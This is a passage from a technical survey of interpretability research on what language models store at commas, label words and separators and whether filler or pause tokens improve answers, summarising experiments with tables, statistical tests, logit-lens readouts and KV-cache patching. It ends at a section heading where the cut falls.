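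The toy stories have a very regular structure, so Tigges and colleagues also used film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They kept reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They then deleted the part of the residual stream along a "sentiment direction" found on other data.

| What they removed | Fall in logit difference | Fall in accuracy |
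|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction at every token | 71% | 38 points |
| Sentiment direction at commas only | 18% | 18 points |
| All variation between commas (each replaced by the average comma) | 17% | 19 points |
| Random directions at every token | Under 1% | Under 1 point |

Tigges and colleagues conclude that commas account for nearly half of the model's use of the sentiment direction, which holds for accuracy, but the share is about a quarter by logit difference. Replacing the entire comma state did about the same damage as removing only the sentiment direction, so most of what the commas contributed to this task probably lay along that direction. The control that removed random directions shows that deletion alone doesn't cause the damage, but it doesn't show that commas are special, since ordinary words late in a clause might store sentiment just as well.

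### Label words in few-shot prompts

Few-shot prompts include solved examples before the real question, such as a film review followed by "Sentiment: Positive". The label word, here "Positive", comes at the end of its example, as a separator might, so it can attend to the whole example. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed that information from the examples collects at the label words in early layers and moves from there to the final position in later layers. They tested this on GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion).

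First they stopped label words from attending to any earlier token in the first five layers, which changed many of the models' answers. Doing this in the last five layers instead had little effect, and neither did doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen words in either set of layers. The random words also lost access to the usual attention sink, so losing the sink can't explain the difference. The result also answers half of the objection to the reconstruction test, because it shows that later computation depends on what the label words collect.

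Wang and colleagues then discarded the examples and kept only the states already computed at the label words and at formatting such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:". They had to include the formatting because with the label words alone, the models tended to predict common words like "the" instead of a label. The table gives average accuracy over four classification tasks.

| What stands in for the examples | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
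|---|---|---|
| The full examples | 51.9% | 56.8% |
| Stored states of the formatting and label words | 45.0% | 55.6% |
| The formatting and label words as plain text | 38.8% | 40.8% |
| Stored states of the formatting and random other words | 40.0% | 31.5% |
| The best of 20 such random choices | 41.7% | 52.3% |

The second and third rows use the same words, but the model computed the words' states after reading the examples in the second row and without reading them in the third. The 15-point gap in GPT-J is good evidence that these states carry useful information from the examples. It doesn't show how much of that information is at the label words, because the colons and other formatting could also attend to the examples. The best random choice also came within about three points in GPT-J, so ordinary words can hold much of what the model needs.

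### Keeping mainly separators in the cache

If separators summarise the text before them, a model should be able to do without attending to most of the earlier words. *SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama 3 8B Instruct without retraining it. Each position could attend to the first three tokens, the 256 most recent ones and every earlier separator (nine kinds of token, including commas, full stops and line breaks). A comma could attend to its own clause, but positions much further on could attend only to the comma of that clause. The test was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with eight worked examples before each problem.

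| Kept besides the first three tokens | Share of the KV cache | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 77.3% |
| 256 recent tokens and nine kinds of separator | 47% | 77.2% |
| 256 recent tokens and four kinds of separator | 38% | 76.9% |
| 256 recent tokens and two kinds of separator | 36% | 70.4% |
| 256 recent tokens and every fourth earlier token | 49% | 72.3% |
| 380 recent tokens and no earlier separators | 48% | About 71% |

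Tests of this kind have an advantage over deletion, because an unusual intervention may itself make accuracy collapse but can't explain why accuracy survives. The most important comparison is with keeping every fourth token, which retains slightly more of the cache and still loses five points. Separators therefore seem to hold more of what the model needs than tokens picked by position. The first three tokens stay in the cache throughout and preserve the usual attention sink, so the separators probably do more than absorb unneeded attention.

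The test provides less evidence about how well separators preserve facts. A GSM8K problem and its solution usually fit within the last 256 tokens, so the distant separators mostly replaced the worked examples. On MMLU, where Chen and colleagues also put solved examples before each question, the method scored 64.7%, compared with 65.7% for the full model and 62.9% for keeping every fourth token.

Chen and colleagues tested recall of facts more directly by hiding a sentence in a long text and asking the model to retrieve it. Llama 3 usually succeeded, which they attribute to the separators. In this version, however, they enlarged the window to 2,048 tokens and restored full attention in the first two and last two layers. The model could still attend to the hidden sentence's own words in those four layers, so the retrieval may not have depended on separators.

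Training can make a model store more at chosen positions. After only 200 steps of fine-tuning with the restricted attention, Llama 3 8B Instruct reached 77.6% on GSM8K, slightly above the original. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (Mu, Li and Goodman, 2023) takes this idea much further. It places a few new "gist" tokens after a prompt and fine-tunes the model with a changed attention mask, so that later tokens can attend to the gist tokens but not to the prompt. The model can then use the prompt only through the gist tokens, whose states a developer can store and reuse. LLaMA-7B and FLAN-T5-XXL compressed prompts by up to 26 times this way with little loss of quality. *Say More with Less* (2024) uses a language model's decoder to turn such compressed states back into short readable prompts that other models can use. Gist tokens show how much a few positions can hold when training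 forces the model to rely on them, but a model isn't forced to rely on an ordinary comma, because later tokens can still attend to the words before it.

### Differences between models

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, tested whether punctuation is necessary and sufficient in three small models. They fine-tuned each model on logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", whose answers are true, false or unknown. Then, at one layer at a time, they tested necessity by setting the residual stream to zero at all full stops and question marks, and sufficiency by setting it to zero everywhere else.

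| Model | Layers where punctuation is both necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek, 1.3 billion parameters | 1 of 24 |
| Gemma 2B | None |

The GPT-2 result is less striking than it sounds, because the question mark comes at the end of the prompt. In GPT-2's last five layers, the question mark alone was both necessary and sufficient. But the last layers of any model have to bring the answer to the position where the model outputs it. If GPT-2 outputs its answer at the question mark, that position will look essential whatever token is there.

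Restoring some of the zeroed tokens can also lower accuracy. GPT-2 did well when Chauhan and colleagues kept only the question mark in layer 4. When they restored other words but not the full stops, accuracy fell, and it fell further as they restored more words. They suggest that the extra tokens dilute the question mark's effect. Whatever the cause, a model that does worse with more information is in an unnatural state, so its failures are poor evidence of which tokens it normally needs.

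In their swap experiment, they avoided the zeros by replacing the state at a puzzle's first full stop with one from another puzzle, then asked about the other puzzle. For example, they gave the full stop after "Dave is nice" the state of the one after "Ben is purple" and asked "Is Ben purple?" In DeepSeek, the answer matched the other puzzle about 20% of the time at most layers but about 60% at layer 4. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, while the swap had hardly any effect in Gemma at any layer. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, swapping the sentence's words but not its full stop lost most of its effect at about the same layer. This is consistent with a transfer of information from the words to the full stop, though it doesn't rule out transfers to other tokens.

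It is unclear why Gemma differs. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that this is because models with longer context windows rely less on full stops, or because Gemma was trained on another model's outputs. But they list DeepSeek's window as 16,000 tokens and Gemma's as 8,000, which doesn't fit the first explanation. The models also differ in size and architecture, and only GPT-2 had all its weights fine-tuned.

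A newer model may treat punctuation as important without storing much there. *What Layers When* (2025) adds gates to Llama 3.2 1B and trains them to set how much of each layer's update to keep at each token. Punctuation and the start-of-text token received unusually high gate values across the layers. The start token had the highest value, yet it can't hold content from the text, so a high gate value isn't evidence of stored content. Prepositions and articles received lower values than content words, although Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the states of function words like these were among the easiest to reconstruct text from.

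An auditor therefore has to test the model at hand. The best first test is to replace the keys and values at the separator after a given fact with those from a conversation in which that fact differs. A second test replaces the keys and values at the words that state the fact and leaves those at the separator unchanged. A third makes the replacement at an ordinary word between the fact and the separator, to check whether punctuation matters more than its neighbours. If this changes the answer as much as the replacement at the separator, the model is spreading the fact over many later tokens, and a probe at the separator has no particular advantage.

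## Testing whether pause and filler tokens improve a model's answers

A row of dots between a question and its answer adds no information, but like the chat template tokens, it gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel. It doesn't increase the number of sequential steps the model can perform. Researchers can test whether a model benefits from these extra positions without examining its internals. They forbid written reasoning, ask the same questions with and without the dots, and compare accuracy.

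### The test and its controls

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, use prompts in this format:

```
Question: What is the atomic number of neon plus 47?
Filler: . . . . . . . . . .
Answer:
```

The instructions tell the model to reply with only the number and mention that ten filler tokens will follow the question. Five solved examples come next, each with a row of dots. The baseline prompt has no dots.

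Some models reason in words even when told not to, so researchers prefill the reply where the developer's software allows it. They write "Answer:" at the start of the assistant's turn, and the model has to continue from there.

Filler could raise accuracy for reasons other than extra computation, so the test needs controls. If the filler comes before the question, the causal mask stops it from attending to the question, although the answer position can still attend to the filler. If accuracy rises just as much, the gain can't come from processing the question at the filler positions. Scrambling a counting sequence shows whether the order of the tokens matters or only the number of positions. Rewording the instructions shows whether the gain comes from telling the model it has extra space rather than from the space itself.

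Both conditions should also use the same problems, because the gains are often small. Brauer and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, 1,500 questions about the sum of two atomic numbers. Counting filler turned 135 wrong answers into right ones. McNemar's test compares this number, *b*, with the number of answers *c* that went from right to wrong:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

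It excludes problems with the same result in both conditions. The reported p-value of about 0.0005 implies that *c* was about 84, for a net gain of roughly 51 problems (3.4 percentage points), or about 3.5 standard errors. Treating the two runs as unrelated samples would put the same gain at only 2.2 standard errors.

### No benefit in most early tests

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced a model's chain of thought with periods, and Sachan ran similar experiments. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reports that in these experiments, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common question-answering and maths benchmarks with filler than when they answered immediately.

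GPT-4 was a partial exception. In a 2023 test where it wrote the filler itself, its accuracy on GSM8K rose by about ten points, and a second prompt gave a similar result. It showed no clear gain on three other maths tasks and didn't benefit in a later test on different problems.

The models might never have learned to use empty positions, or the benchmarks might have contained few problems where parallel work helps. Researchers explored both explanations by training their own models.

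### Training a model to pause

Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, added a pause token to the vocabulary of two models, with 1 billion and 130 million parameters. During pretraining on 200 billion tokens of web text, they inserted pauses at random, about one for every ten positions in a sequence. They skipped the loss wherever the next token was a pause, so the models learned to predict text with pauses in the context but not to generate pauses. When fine-tuning the models for a task, they placed 10 or 50 pauses after each question and ignored all output until the last pause.

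They also tried pauses in only one of the two stages. The table compares each version of the larger model with one that never had pauses.

| Pauses in pretraining | Pauses in fine-tuning and use | Result on nine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Better on eight |
| No | Yes | Smaller gains on about five, worse on GSM8K |
| Yes | No | Clear gains on two |

With pauses in both stages, the score rose by 18 points on SQuAD, where the model finds an answer in a passage, and by 8 points on CommonSenseQA. On GSM8K it rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. The pause token adds 1,024 parameters to a billion-parameter model, so extra parameters can't explain the gains. It's also unlikely that pretraining with pauses simply produced a better model, since most of the benefit disappeared without the pauses (last row).

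But fine-tuning with pauses may help for reasons unrelated to computation at the pauses. In *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with pauses at the ends of sentences or reasoning steps. Every model's average maths accuracy was higher than after ordinary fine-tuning, by 1.7 to 6.3 points. The 6.3 figure is rather uncertain because more than half of that gain came from a single test of 40 problems.

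Kim and colleagues think the pauses change what the model learns. In ordinary fine-tuning, the state at a full stop has to predict the first word of the next sentence. With a pause in between, it no longer has to, and they argue that fine-tuning then overwrites less of the model's earlier knowledge. They tested this by training a small model on one set of artificial number sequences and then on another. The model learned the second set equally well with and without pauses, but its loss on the first set rose to about 6 nats without pauses and only about 1.5 with them. This kind of benefit doesn't require pauses when the model is in use.

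Fine-tuning with pauses could account for part of the improvement Goyal and colleagues found, because the model they tested without pauses was also fine-tuned without them. When they fine-tuned a model with pauses and then removed some of them at inference, performance fell gradually. This suggests that the pauses themselves help, although removing them also makes the prompts less like the ones in fine-tuning.

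Newer methods give the extra tokens a more specific function. *SPOT* (2026) trains pause tokens to represent whole spans of written reasoning, and a developer can then choose where to insert them. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains a model to use abstract tokens in place of a written chain of thought. Because both methods rely on this training, good results from them are not evidence that an ordinary chat model computes anything at a row of dots.

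### Teaching a small transformer to use dots

Pfau and colleagues studied whether an ordinary transformer can learn to compute at dots and what it needs in order to do so. Their main task, 3SUM, presents a list of numbers and asks whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, with tens ignored:

$$\exists\, i, j, k \text{ distinct}: \quad x_i + x_j + x_k = \mathbf{0} \bmod 10$$

In the list 48, 91, 35, 37, the answer is yes, because 48, 35 and 37 give 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 and 8 + 5 + 7 = 20. Checking every triple takes many operations, but most can run in parallel. Four numbers form six pairs, so six dots are enough. In one layer, each dot attends to the two numbers in its pair and adds them, so the dot for 48 and 35 gets 73. In the next layer, each dot attends to the whole list to find a number that completes its sum, here 37. The answer position then attends to the dots to check whether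 any found a match.

A model with four layers and 34 million parameters reached 100% accuracy with filler dots. Without them, it fell further behind as the lists grew to 12 entries, even when trained for five times as many steps, so the advantage doesn't come from longer training.

In an easier task, the model counts pairs that add up to zero, but every digit has been shifted by an amount given only in the last token of the input. The model therefore can't do the sums while it reads the numbers. The filler repeats the shifted numbers with dots in between, which gives the model positions where both the numbers and the shift are available. The model reached 94% with this filler and failed without filler. A document followed by a question has the same structure, because the model reads the document before it gets the question that determines what to look for.

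The models needed specially designed training data to learn this. Pfau and colleagues mixed the dot examples with chains of thought that listed the sum of every pair in a fixed order. No step in such a chain depends on an earlier one, so it demonstrates a method that the model can carry out in parallel at the dots. Chains of thought in which each step depended on the results so far, as it usually does when people solve problems, didn't teach the model to use the dots effectively. Because ordinary text contains mostly this second kind of reasoning, Pfau and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler.

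### Gains without special training

By the end of 2025, some models did benefit from filler tokens. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 mostly easy competition maths problems, giving it ten solved examples and prefilling its reply with "Answer:". Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 51.0% when the numbers from 1 to 300 came between the problem and the answer. In a paired test, the probability of such a difference arising by chance was about 4 in 10 million. Accuracy was 50% with repeated dots and 51% with 300 words of the dummy text "lorem ipsum".

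Repeating the problem five times worked about as well, at 51.2%. Repeats aren't strictly filler, because they contain the problem. They may help because the second copy can attend to the whole first copy, so the model processes the start of the problem again with access to its end.

Greenblatt also tested randomly generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations. The table shows gains in percentage points for six of the models he tested on both sets.

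| Model | Competition: filler | Competition: repeats | Arithmetic: filler | Arithmetic: repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +5.8 | +6.0 | +11.9 | +13.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +6.7 | +7.5 | +13.6 | +17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +7.2 | +6.6 | −21.4 | +15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | +2.1 | +4.0 | +1.2 | +8.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.1 | +4.2 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-4 | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.3 |

Repeats improve accuracy more reliably than filler. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-235B gain clearly from repeats on the competition problems but little or nothing from filler. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on arithmetic drops from 53.2% to 31.8% with filler, even though repeats help it a great deal. The reason is unclear, but a test with filler alone would have wrongly suggested that extra tokens only lower its accuracy. The earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude Opus 3, which rose from 19.2% to 21.9% with five repeats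 and dates from early 2024, well over a year before this test.

The gain from filler is small compared with the gain from written reasoning. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, so filler provided about an eighth of the improvement that written reasoning did. Written reasoning seems to help because of its content rather than its length. Wang and Reid (2026) reached this conclusion in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* by sampling shorter and longer answers to the same question that followed the same plan, using 25 models.

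A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested that the model might treat the filler as a sign that the situation calls for a correct answer. In his original prompt, Greenblatt told the model that the filler gives it extra space to process the problem, so he varied this wording for Opus 4.5.

| What follows the problem | What the prompt says about it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 45.2% |
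| Nothing | Filler will follow, for extra space (false) | 45.8% |
| Numbers from 1 to 300 | Filler will follow, for extra space | 51.1% |
| Numbers from 1 to 300 | Distractor tokens will follow | 51.1% |
| Numbers from 1 to 300 | Nothing | 50.4% |

Adding the tokens helps almost as much without the promise of extra space as with it, and the promise alone has almost no effect. This rules out the wording as the main cause of the improvement for this model. The numbers themselves could still act as a cue, since the model sees them in all three successful conditions.

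### Larger gains on facts and equations

Brauer and colleagues found larger gains in open models, on tasks they designed to have clear intermediate steps. In one-fact addition, the model adds a given number to one it has to recall, such as an atomic number or the age at which a famous person died. In two-fact addition, it adds two atomic numbers. In the letter task, it might have to give the last letter of the capital of an Indian state. The equations task defines variables in terms of one another. For example, if *bec* is 50 and *cad* is 2*bec* − 21, then *cad* is 79, and the model might have to find 2*cad* − 29, which is 129. The prompt also includes variables that aren't needed for the answer, and it gives every value, so the model doesn't have to recall any facts.

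| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | 54% → 72% | | |
| Two-fact addition | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% | 39% → 48% |
| Letter of a name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% | |
| System of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% | 31% → 46% |

These results are for the best filler, which slightly overstates the benefit. But that choice can't explain a rise from 31% to 61%, and every filler length they tried gave a significant gain on the equations. Kimi K2 was tested on an easier version of the equation task, so its results aren't comparable with DeepSeek's. For one-fact addition, they kept only facts that the model could usually recall when asked directly, so the baseline errors come mostly from having to recall a fact and use it in the same step.

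Kimi K2.5 is Moonshot's successor to Kimi K2, with extra training for written reasoning. Brauer and colleagues suppressed that reasoning by prefilling an empty reasoning block, and filler still helped. In another test, Kimi K2.5 wrote the filler itself before answering. It followed the required format in 71% of 1,300 attempts at the equations. On those attempts, accuracy was 28.7% with no filler, 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% when it counted to 25. Discarding the other attempts may have biased these figures somewhat, but the model reasoned in words in only 1% of the attempts, so such reasoning doesn't explain the gains.

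Not every large model benefits. A Qwen3 model with 480 billion parameters gained four points on the letter task and nothing on addition. A model's gain can also depend on the task. DeepSeek V3 gained 30 points on the equations here, but only 1.3 points on Greenblatt's arithmetic expressions, which is within random variation.

### Thirteen models and seventeen kinds of filler

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) compared 13 models on nested arithmetic and multiplication of four-digit numbers. Each prompt had ten solved examples, and the filler was the numbers from 1 to 100. The table shows eight of the models.

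| Model | Arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (no prefilling) | 61.7% → 91.7% | 65.7% → 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (no prefilling) | 99.8% → 99.9% | 98.5% → 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% → 22.8% | 92.0% → 95.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
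| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 13 points. Opus 4.6 gains 30 points on arithmetic, but that figure is much less reliable than the others. Anthropic doesn't allow prefilling for Opus 4.6, and when the prompt asked it to count before answering, the model wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of replies. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those replies. The remaining replies are probably skewed toward easy problems, because a model is more likely to skip the reasoning on a problem it can solve at once. The filler and baseline scores are also no longer based on the same problems.

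Opus 4.5's arithmetic scores suggest how large this bias can be. It scored 67.4% after Baherwani and colleagues discarded the 61% of its replies that contained reasoning, but 57% to 58% when almost no replies contained reasoning. They don't say which result the 13-point gain refers to. The largest gain with prefilling in their comparison of models is 11.2 points. The number may come from another arithmetic run, in which Opus 4.5 reached 58.3%, 12.5 points above the baseline.

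GPT-5.5 solves nearly every problem without filler tokens, which leaves almost no room for improvement. Tests of stronger models will need harder problems to detect any effect.

Their study tested 17 kinds of filler, including counting, Fibonacci numbers, digits of pi, random numbers, animals, US states and dots. Each kind used the same sequence for every problem. Nearly all of them helped Opus 4.5, and none did harm. All 17 helped Qwen3-235B count the variables in a piece of code, but none helped it with arithmetic. For multiplication, the ranking of the fillers reversed with the number of solved examples in the prompt. Random numbers and digits of pi were among the most harmful with no examples and among the best with ten.

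With about 100 tokens of filler and no examples, the average change over all 17 kinds of filler was +0.9 points, with a standard deviation of 5.2. With ten examples, it was +0.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Large differences between kinds therefore occur mostly when the model has no examples showing it what to do with the filler. Differences of about a point between kinds in the ten-example setting could well be noise.

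With ten examples, Qwen3.5-397B had 90.6% accuracy on multiplication, but using lists of animals, fruits or colours as filler reduced this to almost zero. The model could still multiply, but it produced long outputs instead of short answers. Because filler can change the kind of response a model gives, an auditor should read some of the replies before drawing conclusions from a change in accuracy.

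Baherwani and colleagues also tried to train Qwen3-235B to use filler. They used reinforcement learning, rewarded only correct answers, and let the model choose its own filler. On multiplication, it settled on word lists such as the NATO alphabet, colours and fruits within about 30 steps. Its multiplication improved, but filler didn't add to the improvement. In a final test with 10,000 samples, accuracy was 73.6% with random numbers as filler and 73.2% without filler, a difference well within chance. They then fine-tuned the model on filler sequences written by Opus 4.5, and again its accuracy rose equally with and without filler. Learning to copy the tokens can't transfer whatever Opus 4.5 computes at those positions, because the text contains none of that computation. This fits the results of Pfau and colleagues, whose small models needed worked solutions showing what to compute in parallel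 to learn to use filler.

### Extra computation or a change in attention

Filler tokens could help because the model does computation on the question at those extra positions. They could also help without it, since they might act as a cue that changes how the model responds or draw attention away from something unhelpful when the model answers.

The effect of the filler's position is good evidence that some models use filler to work on the question. If filler were only a cue, it should help in either position, but filler before the question gave no gain on the tasks of Brauer and colleagues. In Opus 4.5, repeating the word "pause" after a multiplication problem added 8.9 points, while repeating it before the problem added 1.6. On arithmetic, repeating it after the problem added 6.7 points, and repeating it before lowered the score by 1.6. The comparison isn't perfect, because moving the filler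 also changes its distance from the answer, and attention can depend on distance.

Varying the amount of filler is less informative. If each position adds computation, more filler should help until the model has no more useful computation to do. Opus 4.5's accuracy on arithmetic rises from 46.8% with no filler to 56.5% when the filler counts to 30 and 58.7% when it counts to 100, then falls to 55.5% at 1,000. But most of the gain comes from the first 30 numbers, as would also happen if the filler were a cue that the model recognises quickly.

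The effect of filler tokens depends on more than how many there are. In one-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 scored about 10 points lower with scrambled numbers and letters than with ordered sequences, though apparently still above its baseline. An unpredictable sequence may use up some of the model's capacity at those positions, or it may make the model more likely to give the wrong kind of answer. The accuracy scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

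Baherwani and colleagues tested the computational explanation more directly by changing what the filler could attend to. They gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems with no solved examples. Its accuracy was 57.3% without filler and 60.9% with counting filler. When they blocked the filler positions from attending to any earlier text, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%. In a separate set of runs, accuracy was 41.8% without filler, 47.2% with filler and normal attention, and 48.8% with filler and blocked attention.

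None of this gain can come from the model working on the question at the filler positions, because the block stops information about the question from reaching them. Their states are therefore the same each time. Under the earlier tests for idle positions, the filler is either an attention sink or a constant contribution. It may improve the answer by changing how the last position divides its attention, or by moving the answer further from the question.

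This is a reason not to treat every gain from filler as hidden reasoning, but it covers only one task in one model, and that model benefits little from filler in most tests. The gain of about four points in Qwen3-235B may have a different cause from the gain of 30 points in DeepSeek V3. For DeepSeek V3, Brauer and colleagues also have evidence from inside the model that the filler positions hold information about the particular problem and that the answer depends on it. Outsiders can't examine Opus 4.5 in this way, so the evidence comes from the controls for wording and position, which make computation on the question the more likely explanation but don't prove it.

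Blocking attention from the filler positions to the problem would be more informative on DeepSeek V3's systems of equations, where the gain from filler is much larger, at 30 points. If most of that gain remained, the filler would be helping without processing the equations. If the gain disappeared, it would depend on information the filler positions get from the problem.

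## Reading out what a model computes at filler tokens

Accuracy tests can show that a row of dots helps a model, but not what the model computes at those tokens. Finding that out requires access to the model's internal states, which Brauer and colleagues could examine in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 because both models' weights are public. In their introductory example, the model has to add the atomic numbers of two elements, 77 and 35. It gets the answer wrong without filler but correctly answers 112 with it. The numbers 77, 35 and 112 all appear in the residual stream at the filler tokens between the question and the answer.

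Most of their measurements come from copies of the models compressed to four bits per weight. They first checked that filler still raised accuracy in these copies.

### Attention moves from the question to the dots

Without filler, the position that produces the answer in DeepSeek V3 put 15.8% of its attention on the question at layer 40 of 61, the question's highest share in any layer. With filler between the question and the answer, the question's share at layer 40 fell to 3–4%, while the filler received 13% with 10 dots and 18% with 100. In all conditions, 70–90% of the attention went to the system prompt and the solved examples.

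The filler positions put 5–12% of their attention on the question in the middle layers, and the later dots put 19–23% on earlier dots at layer 40. Brauer and colleagues describe this as a relay from the question through the filler to the answer. They measured attention on one-fact addition, with 100 problems per condition.

Dilution by the extra tokens explains only part of the drop in the question's share of attention. If the ten dots had taken their 13% evenly from all other tokens, the question would still have had nearly 14%. The rest of the drop may simply reflect heads that attend mostly to nearby tokens, which include the end of the question when there is no filler but are mostly dots when there is. The dots could also be attention sinks that pass on nothing.

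### Where the numbers appear

Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to read what the filler positions contain during two-fact addition. They applied it at every layer and position, ignored all tokens that weren't numbers, and counted how often the top-ranked number exactly matched the value they were looking for. The first addend (77 in the example) was clearest at the start of the filler region, the second (35) further along, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. The table gives the best position and layer for reading each value, across 244 problems that DeepSeek V3 solved with ten dots.

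| Value | Best position | Layer | Problems where it was the top number |
|---|---|---|---|
| First addend | The label "Filler:" before the dots | 50 | 78.7% |
| Second addend | A dot | 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum | The answer position | 59 | 88.5% |

Only one of the three best positions is a dot. The label "Filler:" comes right after the question, so it is one of the first tokens that can attend to the whole question, like the end-of-turn marker in a chat template. The model seems to use whatever positions follow the question, and the dots provide more of them.

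The pattern was similar in Kimi K2, with counting instead of dots, and with 50 dots instead of 10. With DeepSeek V3's original 8-bit weights, the best position for the second addend moved by four places and the other two did not change. The Jacobian lens gave the same best position and layer as the logit lens for all three values, with accuracies within two points.

Without filler, the sum was again the clearest value at the answer position in correctly solved problems. The two addends were weaker there, and neither appeared earlier than the other.

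When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly despite the filler, the two addends were still present but the sum was missing. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model had retrieved both facts and failed to add them. At the answer position, the sum is missing partly by definition, because the last layers there represent the model's output, which was wrong. The filler positions provide better evidence. In the pooled readouts from these positions, the correct sum was among the top two numbers for 21.7% of correctly solved problems and 2.0% of the others. But Brauer and colleagues looked only for the correct sum, so they couldn't distinguish adding wrongly from not adding at all.

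Which step is missing also depends on the task. For questions about a letter in the name of a capital city, the city's name was among DeepSeek V3's top two words in 58.3% of the problems it solved correctly and 47.9% of those it got wrong, so in some cases the model probably never retrieved the city.

### Filler compared with written reasoning

The systems of equations allow a comparison between filler and a chain of thought, since the model has to go through the same steps with either. In the earlier example, *bec* is 50, *cad* is 2*bec* − 21, and the question asks for 2*cad* − 29. Starting from 50, the model has to get to 100, 79, 158 and finally 129. Brauer and colleagues averaged the logit-lens readouts over 500 such problems in each of three conditions.

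With no filler, every step appears at the answer position, with the early steps in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. With 25 dots, the values appear in the same order across layers, but they are spread over many positions. With written reasoning, each value appears just before the model writes it. The computation at the dots therefore looks more like the model's ordinary single pass, spread over more positions, than like a silent chain of thought. This is a visual comparison of averages on one task, and Brauer and colleagues don't claim that filler and written reasoning follow different algorithms.

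The result makes sense, since dots add no sequential steps, but it makes the 30-point gain on this task harder to explain. Each step depends on the one before, so extra positions can't shorten the chain. They might make each step more reliable by repeating it, or help the model ignore irrelevant variables, but the readouts don't show which.

Latent reasoning models, an intermediate case, feed the final hidden state at one position back in as the next input, which adds sequential steps without producing text. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied two such methods, Coconut and CODI, in versions of GPT-2 Small. They could decode the expected solution steps from the latent tokens for 71–93% of correct answers, but only 24–36% of wrong ones. On logic problems, the models often gave the same answer with no latent tokens. Training a model to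 use extra positions therefore doesn't guarantee that it needs them, and researchers should check whether it does before interpreting what the positions contain.

### Transplanting the filler from another problem

The logit lens finds information that is recoverable from a hidden state, which, as Barez and colleagues note, the model may not use. Brauer and colleagues tested this with a form of activation patching that replaces part of the KV cache. Suppose the target problem asks for the age at which Kierkegaard died plus 93, which is 42 + 93 = 135. A second problem, the donor, asks the same about Mozart, which is 35 + 93 = 128. The test then has three steps:

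1. Run the model on both prompts and save the keys and values.
2. In the target's cache, replace the keys and values at the filler positions, in every layer, with those from the donor. Leave the rest of the cache unchanged.
3. Let the model produce its next token and see how highly it ranks the donor's answer, 128.

Both prompts have identical filler, so the transplant doesn't change the text. If the filler contributed nothing, or the same thing in every conversation, the transplant would have little effect. In 500 pairs of one-fact problems with 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among all possible next tokens, and became the model's output in 13% of pairs. The table includes the results for the other tasks.

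| Transplanted material | Donor answer's rank before | Places gained | Model gives donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition, all filler | 96 | 85 | 13% |
| Systems of equations, all filler | 236 | 221 | 6.4% |
| First addend, all 53 filler positions | 88 | 70 | 7.4% |
| First addend, 12 positions where the lens finds it | 88 | 65 | 4.4% |
| First addend, the other 41 positions | 88 | 12 | 0.0% |
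| Second addend, all 53 filler positions | 90 | 58 | 2.8% |
| Second addend, 16 positions where the lens finds it | 90 | 49 | 1.1% |
| Second addend, the other 37 positions | 90 | 12 | 0.2% |

The last six rows come from two-fact problems with 50 dots, in which the donor and target share one element and differ in the other. The 12 positions are those where the first addend was the top number in more than 15% of problems at one or more layers. Transplanting only these positions gives 93% of the gain from transplanting the entire filler region, while transplanting the other 41 gives very little. This is good evidence that the lens found information the model uses, at roughly the right positions. It also rules out general disruption as the main cause, because replacing 41 positions should disrupt the model more than replacing 12.

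The information is still spread across positions. When Brauer and colleagues raised the threshold to 20% or 30%, which left fewer positions, the transplant had less effect. An auditor who looked for a single decisive dot would probably miss most of the information.

### Why the donor's answer rarely wins

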